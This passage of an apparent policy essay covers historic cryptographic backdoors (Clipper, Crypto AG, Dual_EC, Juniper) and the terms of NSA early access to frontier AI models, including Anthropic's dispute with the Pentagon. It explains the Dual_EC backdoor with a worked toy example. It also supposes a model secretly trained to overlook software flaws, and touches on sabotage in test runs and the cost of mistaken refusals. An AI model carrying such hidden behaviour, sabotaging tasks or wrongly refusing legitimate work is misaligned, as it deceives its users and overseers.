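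Meanwhile, the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions. George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, learned that he could go to prison for two years if he told anyone but federal agents how his encryption device worked. The office did not give its reasons or say how to appeal. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the order on the other invention, a cheap voice scrambler, that October.

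The agency then tried cooperation. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the scheme a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel worked out. From 1981, authors could send the agency a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director chose two of its members, and the president's science adviser chose the other three. Authors could ignore the result. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared the scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

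By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, reaching an agreement with the authors in both cases. Judging by those figures, the scheme did little harm to research. It may not have protected many secrets either, since the people who most wanted to publish something sensitive could decline to take part. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law article, said the scheme had failed and called for legislation.

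The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, because reviewers and journals saw each paper at the same time. The first look that the NSA proposed to AI companies in 2026 would close that gap. Wallerstein doubted that the 1981 scheme would suit other sciences, because cryptography was a small field, with only a few dozen people publishing fewer than 100 papers a year. Because of AI, cryptography itself is no longer that small. The agency could read every paper in 1981, but papers might now have to wait in a long queue.

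### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper for encrypting phone calls. The NSA had designed it so that the government could listen in. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip would send a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's key. Police with legal authority to tap the call could get both halves from the agencies and use them to decrypt the call.

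According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), the NSA called this kind of arrangement "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". The aim was a system safe from everyone except those who held the keys.

Clipper never gave the government much of an advantage. Civil liberties groups and technology companies objected, and few people outside government bought the phones. Foreign customers had reason to avoid a phone that the United States could tap. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could also encrypt calls so that the police could not unlock them. The chip checked the block of data with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try tens of thousands of fake blocks until the chip accepted one. The plan failed within about three years.

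The cipher inside the Clipper chip was probably sound. The NSA let five outside experts examine it in secret, and they found no weakness. After the agency declassified it in 1998, nobody published a practical attack on the full version. Clipper failed because the government had announced what it wanted and people could refuse it.

### Crypto AG

Some governments unknowingly bought weakened encryption machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company, so they had no chance to refuse them. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970. It sold some customers machines with encryption weak enough for its owners to break. More than 100 countries bought its devices, Swissinfo reports, and Swiss neutrality helped the company win their trust. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had designed the inner workings of one of the company's first electronic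 machines.

The CIA's internal history called the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", according to Le News' *The Swiss company that spied on the world* (2020). The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The advantage lasted about 48 years, although its value must have fallen as customers changed their equipment. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020 after obtaining the CIA's history and German documents.

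A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that the secret had spread among intelligence agencies without reaching the people supposed to supervise them. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a blog post that translates the inquiry's findings, says that the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 who owned the company. It then used the weak encryption to read other countries' messages, later with American consent. At first only the head of the service and at most two other employees knew. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. No defence minister heard about the operation until August 2019. When the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services asked specifically about cryptology in 2007 and 2009, the defence ministry did not mention Crypto AG.

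Swiss spies benefited from the weak encryption in Crypto AG's machines. Swiss officials could check the machines they used themselves, and the inquiry believed that these were secure. But another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weak devices to Swiss federal agencies and to the bank UBS, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF, which left Switzerland exposed too.

### How Dual_EC_DRBG worked

Encryption software needs random numbers, partly to make keys. A computer gathers a little true randomness and uses it to set a secret number, called the state. A formula called a random-number generator computes an output from the state, replaces the state with a new one, and repeats, producing a long series of outputs. Some outputs become secret keys, but the software sends others over the network unencrypted, for example to identify a new connection. Sending them is safe only if nobody can work out the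 state from an output.

Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual_EC for short, is a generator that uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding the point to itself that many times, by a special rule that always gives another point on the curve. If x(…) means the first coordinate of a point and s is the current state, the generator does two things:

- It outputs x(sQ) with the first 16 bits removed.
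- It changes the state to s' = x(sP).

An eavesdropper who has an output should be unable to find s, because reversing the multiplication is the hard problem that elliptic-curve encryption relies on. But P and Q lie on the same curve, so there is a number e for which P = eQ. Anyone who knows e can recover the next state as follows:

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits.
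2. For each possibility, use the curve's equation to look for a point with that first coordinate. One of the points found will be sQ or its mirror image, which works equally well.
3. Multiply the point by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, the right guess gives sP.
4. Take the first coordinate of the result, which is s', the generator's next state.
5. Compute what the generator would output from s' and compare this with later traffic to see which guess was right.

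Without having to find s, the attacker can then compute every later output, including the ones that become secret keys, until the generator takes in fresh randomness.

A toy version with no missing bits shows why this works. It uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 and keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by 17. Q is (5, 1) and e is 3, so P = 3Q = (10, 6). If the state is 2, the generator outputs x(2Q), which is 6, and moves to state x(2P), which is 16. An eavesdropper sees the 6, finds the point (6, 3) and triples it to get (16, 13). The eavesdropper now knows that the state is 16 and the next output will be x(16Q), which is 10.

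Anyone could find e on a curve this small by trying every number, but the real curve has about 2^256 points, which is too many to try. But a person who chooses the two points can know e from the start by picking a secret number and using it to compute one point from the other. The usual precaution is to generate the points by a public procedure that prevents anyone from choosing them this way.

### How Dual_EC became a standard

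The NSA designed Dual_EC and supplied its points. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its path through three standards bodies. In 2003 the international body ISO was well advanced with a standard for random-number generators that did not include Dual_EC. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included it. ISO published a standard with Dual_EC in 2005, and NIST followed in June 2006. The American body ANSI also adopted it.

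John Kelsey, one of the two NIST authors, asked in October 2004 where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who worked on the ANSI standard, replied that Q was in essence a public key whose private key was some random number. He added that Q could have been generated by a safer procedure, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not understood why this mattered. In a draft, he had asked for help from someone who knew more mathematics, such as "one of the NSA guys".

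The NSA told the standards committee that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST added instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points but advised against doing so, and a product could get government certification only if it used the NSA's points.

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly showed how someone who knew the secret number e could predict the generator's output. They did not claim that anyone knew it. In response to later criticism, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone did, and it kept Dual_EC in the standard. Dozens of commercial products offered the generator, although most experts assumed that nobody would use one so slow and suspicious. It was the default in BSAFE, a software library from RSA Security.

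In September 2013, newspapers reported on NSA documents from Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST soon withdrew its recommendation and later removed Dual_EC from the standard. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual_EC the default. The company denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

Bernstein and other researchers tested how useful the weakness would have been. They did not know e for the official points, so they substituted their own in real software. On a 16-processor cluster, they could recover the secret state of one version of BSAFE in under three seconds and that of another in about an hour.

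Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in 2014 that the agency wanted to use Dual_EC itself and expected nobody else would because it was ugly and slow. He may have believed this, but it doesn't explain the reported payment or the instruction to Johnson. Nobody has published e, so outsiders can't prove that the NSA had it, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. If the NSA did have e, its advantage lasted about seven years from NIST's adoption of Dual_EC, six of them after the public warning.

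### How an intruder took over Juniper's version

The network company Juniper added Dual_EC to its NetScreen security devices in October 2008. Organisations, including parts of the US government, used the devices to protect connections between offices. Juniper chose its own Q and never explained how. It said that a second generator processed Dual_EC's output before anyone saw it, which would have blocked the attack.

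Checkoway and colleagues found that the second generator never ran, because the counter that controlled it was already past its limit when the program reached that step. The device sends a random number unencrypted, and in the same release Juniper had lengthened that number from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to recover the first generator's state, so the old length would have prevented an attack that the new one made easy.

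In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. The change let anyone who knew the secret number for the new Q decrypt traffic, and it shut out anyone who had known the old number. Juniper found the change in a code review and announced it in December 2015. The researchers confirmed the danger by buying a device, installing a Q of their own and decrypting its connections. They could not identify the intruder, but Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation had linked the break-in to a Chinese state hacking group.

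EternalBlue became dangerous to others when someone stole it from the NSA, but Juniper's intruder needed nothing from the agency and only had to replace a constant in Dual_EC. Because the outputs still looked random, no test of the device could have revealed the change to someone who didn't know the secret number. "Nobody but us" also depends on the underlying mathematical problem staying hard to solve. If the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 affect the curve that Dual_EC used, as some experts suspect, someone able to exploit them might compute e and read old traffic they had recorded.

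### Comparing these cases with AI models

The leads differ greatly in length, and they ended in different ways.

| Secret | Approximate length of the lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years | Academics discovered it |
| GCHQ's working public-key method | 3 years | Academics discovered it |
| Control of Crypto AG | 48 years | The CIA sold the company |
| Dual_EC | 7 years | A leak |
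| Juniper's replaced point | 3 years | The company's code review |

When an agency's lead rested on an idea, other people eventually had the same idea. The separate discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this now happens within months, so an agency can't count on a lead of anything like 16 years.

Rediscovery did much less to erode leads that came from control over a product or standard. Shumow and Ferguson published the problem with Dual_EC in 2007, but products went on using it. Competition between AI companies might do as little to erode an agency's lead if the agency secretly persuaded a developer to train a model to overlook certain software flaws. No public evidence shows this has happened. But such training could be harder to detect than the problem with Dual_EC, whose formula and points anyone could read. Developers of closed models don't publish their weights, and even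 someone who had the weights might not find the hidden behaviour.

The NSA also still has two missions, and outsiders still can't tell which one its advice serves. It assured people that DES had no mathematical weakness, which was true of the tables, and that it had generated the points for Dual_EC securely, but it kept its reasons secret both times. People who hear the agency's classified case for delaying an AI model or replacing an encryption method are in the same position. The advice may be excellent, as it was on the tables, but the agency's confidence is not much evidence either way.

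The NSA's influence in these cases came largely from expertise that others lacked. Kelsey relied on the NSA's mathematicians to judge the NSA's own design. CAISI could similarly rely on the agency when officials decide which models count as dangerous. CAISI is better placed than Kelsey was in one respect, because it can run the models itself and compare its results with the agency's.

The largest difference is that the NSA and GCHQ once employed many of the world's best cryptographers, while in 2026 the NSA learned of important weaknesses from companies. A company can warn customers, publish its findings or refuse to cooperate, none of which an agency's own mathematician can easily do. But IBM's behaviour is a reason not to rely on companies doing so. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis the whole time it was secret, and said nothing because it accepted the government's argument about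 national security. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to withhold the details of their findings, although they joined in warning the public that something was wrong.

AI models are also far more general than the NSA's earlier advantages. Differential cryptanalysis is useful only against ciphers, and control of Crypto AG helped only against that company's customers. An agency can use one AI model to search for software flaws, study encryption and sort intercepted messages, so a single head start could help it in several ways. This generality also helps defenders once they have the model, whereas Crypto AG's customers had no comparable tool for checking their machines.

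### What is missing from the record

These cases support the claim that an intelligence agency can use early or secret knowledge to gain a lasting advantage over foreign governments, sometimes for years. They also show that an agency will sometimes weaken products its own citizens use. They give much less support to the fear that it will use such advantages against domestic opponents, because none includes a known example of this. The people most clearly harmed were foreign officials who trusted Crypto AG and customers who trusted Juniper.

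But the sample is badly skewed. Outsiders know about these cases because academics repeated a discovery, someone leaked documents, or an agency declassified its records. Suppose an agency had 20 secret advantages and each had a one-in-four chance of becoming public. Outsiders would know about five on average and could not tell whether the other 15 had lasted a month or half a century. RAND's researchers could partly correct for this when they studied software flaws, because their source showed them flaws that were still secret, but historians of the NSA have no such source.

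Failures that stayed secret are also missing from the public record. A foreign service might have discovered one of the agency's hidden weaknesses and used it against Americans for years, and officials would have had good reason to keep that quiet. The agency's successes at protecting people are also hard to count, since the public learned why the DES tables were strong only after academics had found the attack they resisted. The Swiss inquiry found that the country's intelligence service had broken the rules by destroying some of its correspondence with foreign partners between 2011 and 2014, so even investigators with full legal access could not be sure they had seen everything important.

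## Limiting what access covers

The simplest safeguard against misuse of early access is to give an agency less of it. Executive Order 14409 leaves most terms of access open. The text in the Federal Register doesn't cap queries, restrict who holds the weights or require anything to be deleted. It also gives companies and citizens no rights they could enforce in court. The law firm WilmerHale, in a note to clients titled *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, expects developers to negotiate what they hand over, how the government treats model weights, how long access lasts and who receives it. Because the resulting framework is unpublished, outsiders don't know what terms the developers got.

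### What a developer can limit

| Setting | Tighter limit | Advantage it mainly reduces | Cost to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A civilian tester holds the account | Hacking and surveillance, unless the tester passes access on | Less knowledge of secret attack methods |
| Form | Company-run service, with no government copy or weights | Surveillance, and hacking after the test ends | No tests on classified networks |
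| Safeguards | Developer removes them only for the subject under test | Surveillance | Very low |
| Safeguards | Developer leaves them all on | Hacking and surveillance | High, because refusals hide ability |
| Queries | A cap on runs or tokens | Surveillance, and hacking to a lesser degree | Testers miss rare behaviour |
| Duration | A fixed end date | Hacking and early knowledge | Less time to investigate and fix problems |
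| Purpose | Measurement only, on listed targets | Hacking | Less realistic tests |
| At the end | Testers report every real flaw to its manufacturer | Hacking | Staff time |
| At the end | Testers delete exploits and transcripts but keep scores | Hacking | Harder to recheck a result |
| Role | Testers don't choose the trusted partners | Choosing who else gets access | None |

Limiting the scope of access helps least with the problem of early knowledge, because officials test a model to learn what it can do. The main way to shrink their lead is to tell other people the results at the same time.

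The form of access matters most for surveillance. An agency that wants a model to sort intercepted messages is unlikely to send classified intercepts to a company's ordinary servers. With a copy of the model on a classified network, it wouldn't have to. A copy there also makes some useful tests possible, such as whether the model can break into a particular military system, so the NSA has a legitimate reason to want one.

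A query cap also limits surveillance more than hacking. A year of messages from the million people in the earlier example comes to about 490 billion tokens. A cap of 10 billion would cover only about 20,000 of those people, but it might be plenty for finding software flaws. The cap also limits how much testers see. If a model sabotages its task once in 1,000 runs, testers have a 26% chance of catching it at least once in 300 runs, and they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance.

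### Testing without safeguards

If testers give a model 100 hacking tasks and it solves 20, fails 10 and refuses 70, it could be capable of solving anywhere from 20 to 90 of them. CAISI can often avoid this problem because developers give it versions with fewer safeguards. Testers also need the public version for a separate test of whether its safeguards work.

The version of a model without safeguards gives the most accurate score on a hacking test, but it is also the most useful version for a real break-in. Developers can reduce the danger by removing safeguards only in the subject under test. Someone measuring hacking ability, for example, doesn't need a model that will also rank citizens by their politics. This is already practical, since Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with the safeguards removed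 in some areas.

That leaves hacking itself, where testing and misuse require the same ability, so it helps more to limit where the model runs and what testers aim it at. Testing on a simulated network like AISI's Zero Energy should reveal fewer flaws that can be exploited elsewhere than testing on a commercial product would, though the results may also be less informative about real targets. Forethought wants developers to protect models that lack guardrails so well that even their own senior executives can't get unauthorised access. It would make sense for those protections to keep out senior officials too.

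### Three designs

| | AISI | CAISI | NSA-led process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | UK science department | US Commerce Department | US Defense Department |
| Spying or hacking operations | None | None | Yes |
| Subjects | Hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Hacking, biology, chemistry | Hacking |
| Published results | Often | Officials paused them in June 2026 | None |
| Spy agencies' route to models | AISI has given British agencies access to Mythos | Evaluators from other agencies can take part | Direct |

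None of these designs keeps intelligence agencies away from the models, and the NSA belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce that CAISI runs. Naming a civilian body as the account holder is therefore a weak limit unless the agreement also covers what that body may pass on. An intelligence agency gains little if it lends two experts and receives a score, but with its own login it gains about as much as it would by going to the developer.

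The NSA-led process has the narrowest subject and the clearest time limit, but it gives one agency several jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and standing to catch the NSA's errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres don't rely on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work, but they do rely on the Pentagon, and the NSA sponsors one of the proposed centres. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would make it harder for officials to choose partners out of favouritism.

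CISA and the Treasury formally share responsibility for the classified tests. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and that the Treasury's experience is mainly with threats to banks. The NSA probably has most of the relevant skill.

### Who should lead

In April 2026 both the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The following month the administration split over who should be in charge. One person quoted by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and that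 Commerce officials resisted. CAISI announced its May agreements, but the announcement disappeared from its website days later.

The case for the intelligence agencies is that they have skills and secrets that civilian testers lack. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, and some of their best tools have long been highly classified, as VandeHei points out. A civilian tester can compare a model only with publicly known attacks. The NSA may recognise an apparently new technique as one that a foreign service already uses, and it can try the model against defences that outsiders have never seen. A tester without that knowledge could badly underrate a model, or raise the alarm about a technique that every serious intelligence service can already stop.

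Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, accepts most of this but argues that the agencies shouldn't be in charge of model assessment, because AI also raises biological and chemical risks, which are not the NSA's speciality. Senator Budd's office took a similar position in a June letter, which praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside it and, where possible, keep publishing. CAISI had used public reports to warn developers about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could not have done in a classified report.

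Some federal officials doubted that any part of government should have models before release, because foreign spies might target the office holding them, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. This is a good argument for company-run access, but it doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

The June order gave the intelligence side most of what it wanted, but the argument from skill supports a narrower role, in which NSA staff write tests and judge results. They could do most of that work on a system that CAISI controls, but testing on classified networks requires people and computers with the right clearances.

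### A wall inside one agency

If the NSA does hold a model, it could separate the staff who test it from the operators who break into foreign networks. Operators could suggest tasks, but the testers would send back only scores. Exploits would go to manufacturers, or to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process if someone wanted to keep them secret. Testers would lose some informal contact with the people who know how intrusions work, though the suggested tasks would make up for part of that.

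Intelligence agencies are good at keeping secrets from their own staff, as the Swiss service did with Crypto AG. But the NSA has tended to bring its defensive and spying missions together. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the agency's defensive directorate into a separate organisation. In 2016 the NSA merged it with the spying side instead. In 2019 the agency created a new cybersecurity directorate under the NSA director, who also commands the military's hackers at Cyber Command.

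A wall between teams would therefore stop a junior operator from borrowing an exploit, but it would not stop a director who wanted one. No public account of the NSA's work with Mythos mentions such a wall, although different teams may have tested American networks and studied foreign ones.

### Several bodies at once

Giving several independent bodies the model on the same day limits an agency's advantage without relying on one director's restraint. The earlier example of two states had one outside tester. If there are three, and each independently finds half of the flaws that an agency would like to keep secret, the agency is left with an eighth of them. But if each holder has a 2% chance of leaking the model, going from one holder to four raises the chance of at least one leak to about 8%. Giving testers access through company-run accounts makes a leak less serious, because the testers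 never have the weights.

The testers also need to answer to different authorities, but the American agencies all answer to the same one. AISI answers to a foreign government, which made it a valuable check but also easy to leave out. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic launched the model for approved partners on 1 September without first letting AISI test it, although similar American organisations had received it.

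After the June export controls, a University of Surrey paper proposed that governments guarantee one another access instead of relying on commercial contracts. Breaking such a guarantee would at least harm diplomatic relations. But Washington can't easily promise Britain a model that a private company is free to withhold from both governments.

### A 30-day test

Suppose an agency gets a model for 30 days on the company's servers, with the safeguards against hacking turned off. It may start 2,000 runs of up to five million tokens each. It uses 1,500 runs to try each of its 300 test tasks five times, and 300 of those runs involve commercial products. It uses the other 500 runs on software that interests its spies. If one in ten of these 800 runs on real software finds a serious new flaw, the agency finishes with 80 flaws, 30 from legitimate tests and 50 from the other runs.

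Cutting the cap to 1,500 runs would remove 50 of the 80 flaws. The other 30 would remain unless the agency had to report them or test on purpose-built software. If the agency kept all 80 secret, about 69 would still be secret after a year at the slow rate from RAND's data, and about 11 at the assumed fast rate.

The agency would also keep knowledge and software that are hard to delete. A description of a flaw can fit on a page, so a tester's notes could preserve it after the transcripts are deleted. Staff would know which defences the model could get past and roughly when foreign hackers would have the same ability, and they would still have the software they had written to direct the model.

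The agency could not search for another flaw after its access ended on day 30. Under the cap, it could have used the model to read a year of messages from at most 20,000 people, and only by sending those messages to the company. The company could also see from its logs which software the agency had searched. If the agency had a copy of the weights on its own computers, the cap and the end date would hold only as long as its staff chose to respect them.

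### Limits in a crisis

In a crisis, officials will ask for more time and fewer restrictions, and they may be right to. If hackers were shutting down hospitals, few people would want the defenders to lose their best model on day 30. The Brennan Center observes that even in normal times, it is unclear what happens if the access period ends before the government has finished its tests or while it still disagrees with the developer.

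Caps, deadlines and stated purposes are the easiest limits to drop. A company can raise a cap in minutes, and an agency can describe almost any urgent work as a test. The director can lift a wall, probably in secret. Developers could prepare by agreeing in advance on an emergency extension, such as seven more days if a second body consents, after which access ends automatically.

Keeping the weights on the company's servers is a stronger limit. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that no leader can unilaterally remove terms of service that the technology itself enforces. An agency without the weights has to persuade or force the company to give it more access, so at least some people outside the agency will know. But the government can put heavy pressure on a company, as it did on Anthropic. The limit also weakens defence, as the NSA's loss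 of Mythos 5 showed.

A developer can end simultaneous access overnight by closing an ally's account, but the ally's testers keep what they have already learned. Reporting flaws during the test, rather than at the end, is harder to undo, because no emergency order can make a flaw secret again once the manufacturer has released a patch.

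## Restricting what agencies may do with a model

An agency can have a model and still be forbidden to use it for certain work. The restriction can come from the law, the agency's contract with the developer, or the developer's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models). The developer can also build a restriction into the model by training it to refuse some requests.

| Place | Who can change it | Who can detect a breach | On a classified network |
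|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Congress; courts and government lawyers can change how they read it | Inspectors, courts, congressional committees | It still applies, but only people with clearances can check |
| Contract | The agency and developer together | Either party, if it can see the work | The developer relies on its cleared staff or the agency's word |
| Usage policy | The developer, unless the contract fixes the terms | The developer, from its logs | The developer may have no logs to read |
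| Trained refusals | The developer, or anyone who can retrain the weights | Whoever reads the logs, if a user gets round a refusal | They keep working until someone removes them |

Unlike a contract or a usage policy, a law binds an agency whichever model it uses. An agency can escape the other two by switching to another supplier or an open-weight model. But the agency's own lawyers usually decide first what a law permits, and when the work is secret, people outside the agency may never review that decision.

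Usage policies are easy to change, and developers have tended to loosen them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and that Google dropped a similar ban on surveillance and weapons in 2025. Even a strict policy is hard to enforce on work the company can't see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

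Trained refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring how an agency uses a model, but the model has to judge from the request alone. Suppose an official asks which phones were near three addresses on three evenings. The addresses could be bomb sites or the homes of opposition organisers, and the request may not show which. Mistaken refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. If a model received 10,000 proper requests daily and wrongly refused 1% of them, it would obstruct staff 100 times a day.

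The Pentagon has asked for models that refuse less. A contract document the Pentagon released in a freedom of information lawsuit describes OpenAI "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation.

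### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In February 2026 its model Claude was still the only one available there, through the contractor Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

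Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused on 26 February.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each exclusion. He argued that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. He gave the example of data that agencies buy without a warrant, which a powerful model can assemble into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models weren't reliable enough, so this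 objection could lapse as models improve. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions.

Officials said that the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses. They also worried that the software might stop working when they needed it. The Pentagon says this worry arose because an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic disputes this account. Lawfare accepted that relying on such a supplier raised real concerns, but thought the government's response went beyond what the law allowed.

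The Pentagon and Anthropic may have been closer to agreement than they sounded. A person familiar with the talks said the Pentagon had offered terms that used some of Anthropic's wording on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

Neither exclusion covered hacking or code-breaking. Amodei's statement listed "cyber operations" among national security agencies' existing uses of Claude. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both exclusions, the NSA could have used Anthropic's models to break into foreign networks.

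### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei had complained that the government normally reserved this label for foreign adversaries and had never applied it to an American company. He also argued that labelling Claude a danger contradicted the government's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which treated Claude as essential.

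The label was narrower than it sounded. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) states that it covered customers' use of Claude only as a direct part of their contracts with the department. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* reports that government lawyers later told a court that one of the designations would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for the department's national security systems. This position is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of sabotage.

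Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, a federal judge suspended one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

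The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not use old versions forever. On this reading, a developer could become a security risk by training a model to refuse something the customer considers lawful. Because every frontier developer trains its models, the ruling gives the defence secretary leverage over all of these companies.

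Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. The majority partly addressed this concern by finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

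On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). Until it does, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

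### How the NSA kept the models

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, even though it is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Claude. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* noted that the military was broadening its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security. In August DiMolfetta wrote that the NSA had "gotten carveouts with the company". These could be exceptions to the Pentagon's ban, which would let the agency keep using the models, or exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy, which would let it do more with them.

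The White House directive of June 2026, NSPM-11, created a formal process for exceptions of the first kind. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year to keep working with a company that the directive would otherwise exclude, for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence and "mission-critical applications". They must report each waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the directive doesn't require them to tell Congress. The NSA began using Mythos before these waivers existed, so its use must at first have had some other basis.

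The contract officials were planning in May would have barred the use of Anthropic's model on Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use". If the NSA worked under similar terms, it accepted limits much like those that another part of the department had called unworkable. The NSA mainly studies foreign networks, so it may have had little need for the forbidden uses.

The rest of the military missed the 180-day deadline in its order, which fell on 2 September. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, regardless of who made it.

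### Terms other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks as Anthropic's deadline expired, and published some of the wording. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the eight companies in the Pentagon's May announcement agreed to "lawful operational use". They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth that the department had given Congress no other details of these contracts (Warren (2026)).

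| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms | The other seven companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | No clause allowing every lawful use | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not shown to Congress by July |
| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Not shown to Congress by July |

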